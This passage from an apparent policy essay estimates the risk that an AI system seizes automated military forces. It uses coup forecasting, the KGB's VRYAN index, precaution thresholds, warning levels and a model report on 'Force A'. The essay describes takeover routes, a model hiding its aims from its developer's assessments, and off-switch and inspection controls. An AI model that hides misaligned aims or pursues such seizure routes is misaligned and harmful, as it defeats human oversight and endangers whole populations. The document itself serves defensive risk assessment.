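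Companies also combine probabilities expressed in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in its models "very unlikely." It bases this on four claims, two of which it grades "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely." Several modest reasons can together justify a strong conclusion if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Here one company made all four assessments of its own models, and a model skilled at hiding its aims might mislead it each time.

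**Coup forecasting.** Coups are the nearest thing to a takeover with a long record. Students at the London School of Economics built statistical models from data on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024, which they describe in LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* They found four strong predictors:

- The armed forces' influence in government, which was more than six times as important as any other variable.
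- A coup in the past five years, which went with an increase of about 10 percentage points in predicted risk.
- Judicial limits on the executive. Surprisingly, stronger limits went with higher risk, perhaps because rulers in some countries use the courts as a weapon.
- A decline in electoral democracy, especially in countries between democracy and autocracy.

Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own.

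The students report individual successes and failures but no overall accuracy. One model compares a country with the past cases most like it. For Burkina Faso, nine of the ten closest cases were followed by coups, so the model gave it a high probability. The models missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. We can't judge how good the models are from these examples without knowing how many false alarms they gave. Even an overall accuracy figure could mislead, because coups are rare. If 3 of 150 countries had coups in a year, a forecaster who never predicted one would be right 98 percent of the time.

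The students' results are a weak basis for estimating the risk of AI takeover. Their best predictor reflects what officers can do in a government they already dominate, and an AI system holds no such position. Past coups are also no guide to the effect of automation, which was almost absent from them, or to how often an AI system would want power.

Political scientists divide the causes of coups into disposition (whether people want to seize power) and opportunity (whether they can). These roughly match the two terms of the takeover formula, attempt and success. The students found that the strongest predictors of coups captured both disposition and opportunity, which is another reason not to treat attempt and success as independent.

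They also found that rapid change predicted coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. They measured change with a z-score, which is a country's current risk minus its historical average, divided by how much that risk usually varies. In 2024 Haiti's predicted probability was only about 0.3, but its z-score was 1.57, and the students say a coup followed within weeks. An analyst could do the same with route scores. If a force had averaged 0.30 on Route 1, usually varying by 0.05, a rise to 0.40 would give a z-score of 2. The method works less well if every army is automating steadily, because nearly every force will then be above its own average every year.

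### The KGB's index of danger

In the 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, built a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. Most of what is publicly known about how the model worked comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the US president. The National Security Archive, a research organization in Washington, obtained the review's release in 2015.

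The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack." According to the review, it reportedly combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, which about 200 KGB employees kept up to date. Soviet experts chose the items from factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and calculated Soviet power on the same scale. The KGB considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 70 comfortable, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received monthly results.

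The KGB also sent officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. Their instructions covered war plans, the movements of senior officials, the flow of money and gold on Wall Street, and sales of fine jewelry and rare paintings.

In terms of the takeover formula, VRYAN estimated only whether an American attack could succeed. The KGB's analysts assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack, so they read a falling score as a growing danger. But the score could fall because the Soviet economy was doing badly, even if nobody in Washington had considered a first strike. Someone who reads a rising index of military automation as a rising chance that an AI system will attempt a takeover likewise assumes that a greater ability to succeed makes an attempt more likely.

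The score's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. The Board relays a report that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within weeks of the score falling below 40. But it found no evidence that the Politburo ever based plans on the model, which was apparently not tied to any military plans. The Board thought a seemingly scientific figure would have appealed to these leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. In a 1988 estimate, US intelligence considered it possible that VRYAN's results contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

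American analysts disagreed about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert in November 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In an analysis the following month, since published by the National Security Archive, the CIA held that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger.'" The Board concluded in 1990 that the fear had been genuine. The CIA (1997) later added that the Kremlin exploited the scare for domestic political purposes, which it could have done whether or not the fear was real.

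The Board mainly criticized US analysts for settling on one interpretation and explaining away the evidence against it. It wanted them to set out each plausible interpretation with separate weights for its likelihood and for the harm that would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. Analysts in 1984 might reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation, but mistaking fear for propaganda could have led to provocative exercises and perhaps a war, while the opposite mistake would have done little harm.

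### When a warning should lead to action

The Board's two weights lead to the rule that a precaution is worthwhile if its cost is less than the chance of the event times the loss the precaution would prevent.

Suppose a takeover would cost a country 10,000 units, testing all its off-switches would cost 1, and disconnecting half its weapons from the network would cost 200. If either precaution were certain to prevent a takeover, testing would be worthwhile when the chance of takeover exceeds 0.0001, and disconnecting when it exceeds 0.02. Testing is worthwhile in all six cases in the first table, but disconnecting is worthwhile only in the case with high automation and a 0.20 chance of an attempt. Two people whose estimates of the chance of an attempt differ by a factor of twenty can therefore agree to test the switches. Even if testing prevented only a tenth of takeovers, it would be worthwhile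 in five of the six cases.

Each action needs its own threshold, and a warning level is most useful when it names the action. The levels below are for Route 1, assume expert-level AI, and use the invented link between scores and success from the capability table.

| Level | Chance that an attempt would succeed | Route 1 score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5 percent | Below 0.19 | Inspect the force every year |
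| 2 | 5 to 15 percent | 0.19 to 0.47 | Test off-switches without notice, and link no more weapons to the shared network |
| 3 | Above 15 percent | Above 0.47 | Bar AI systems from sending orders to weapons, and divide command among several officers |

Some warnings will be wrong wherever the thresholds are set. Suppose an attempt follows in 10 of every 1,000 years of observation, counting each country's years separately. A system that warns of nine of these attempts and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years would give 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. After several false alarms, officials might ignore the next warning. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attempts, and the LSE students point out that the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

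The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. An unnecessary inspection wastes some money, but if a government responded to a high score by attacking a rival's automated army before an AI system could seize it, a false alarm could start a war. A government can take every action in the table within its own forces and later undo it.

### What to publish

A report on Force A could take any of four forms.

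| Form | Result for Force A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.50 | Forces B and C get the same number |
| Profile | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | Readers have to work out which scores matter |
| Route scores | 0.6 on Route 1, 0.1 on Routes 2 and 3 | Readers may mistake them for chances of success |
| Warning level | Level 2 or 3 on Route 1 | The level hides the evidence and the assumptions behind it |

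The most useful report would probably lead with the warning level, because it is tied to an action, and then give the route scores and the profile so that other analysts can check the level. A single number, like the one IMD's clock gives, is better suited to a headline. If the report gives a probability of takeover at all, it should state the chance of an attempt separately. Otherwise a reader who sees the probability rise can't tell whether the army has changed or the analyst has become more worried about AI.

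Once a measure affects a country's reputation or its obligations, the government has a reason to automate in ways the measure doesn't count. If inspectors count weapons that fire without approval, an army can add an operator who approves every target within seconds. If they count robots in arms factories, a ministry can move production to a civilian plant. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because officials who have to reduce a score will look for the easiest way to do it, which may leave the danger unchanged.

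Unannounced exercises are harder to prepare for than a review of written rules. Inspectors could also keep some measures unpublished or change them from year to year, though outsiders would then find it harder to check the results and compare them over time.

Voluntary participation causes a similar problem. METR let each company withdraw from its assessment without public notice until the company approved the release of its private information. METR acknowledges that this limits accountability, but companies might not have granted access otherwise. If armed forces could withdraw in the same way, those with the worst results would be the most likely to do so, and the published reports would understate the risk.

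### A model report on Force A

The draft below gives no overall probability of takeover, but its figures imply a range from about 0.1 to 4 percent if the force stayed the same for ten years. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the chance of an attempt. The last paragraph lists developments that would change a judgment, as the Board's review recommends.

> **Force A: risk of seizure by an AI system that keeps people at work (Route 1).** This assessment concerns a 30-day seizure by an AI system about as good as leading human experts at hacking, planning and persuasion, against defenders who have no AI nearly as capable. The figures would be much too low for a far superhuman system. Between 30 and 60 percent of Force A's combat output comes from weapons that need no operator, that commanders could not stop, and that one AI system could command. The range is wide because inspectors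 measured these properties separately, and the limited number of linked weapons sets its upper end. If such a system tried to seize the force, its chance of success would be roughly 9 to 20 percent, a judgment made without past cases. Estimates of the chance that a system will try within ten years run from 1 to 20 percent and do not depend on the inspectors' measurements of Force A. Force A scores 0.1 on Routes 2 and 3 because people still do most of the production and upkeep. Munitions would last about 67 days without factory workers, so a shortage would not end a 30-day seizure. The inspection did not cover attempts that rely on persuading people instead of commanding weapons (Route 4). The warning level is 3 at the upper end of the 30 to 60 percent range and 2 at the lower end. Until inspectors have narrowed that range, the army should apply level 3 and bar AI systems from sending orders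 to weapons. Within 90 days, inspectors should record all three properties together for each type of weapon and test the off-switches without notice. A successful test of off-switches that work whatever the software does would lower the warning level. The assessment lapses after a year, but inspectors should redo it sooner if a developer releases a much more capable model, the army links more weapons to its network, or an AI system gains permission to issue orders.
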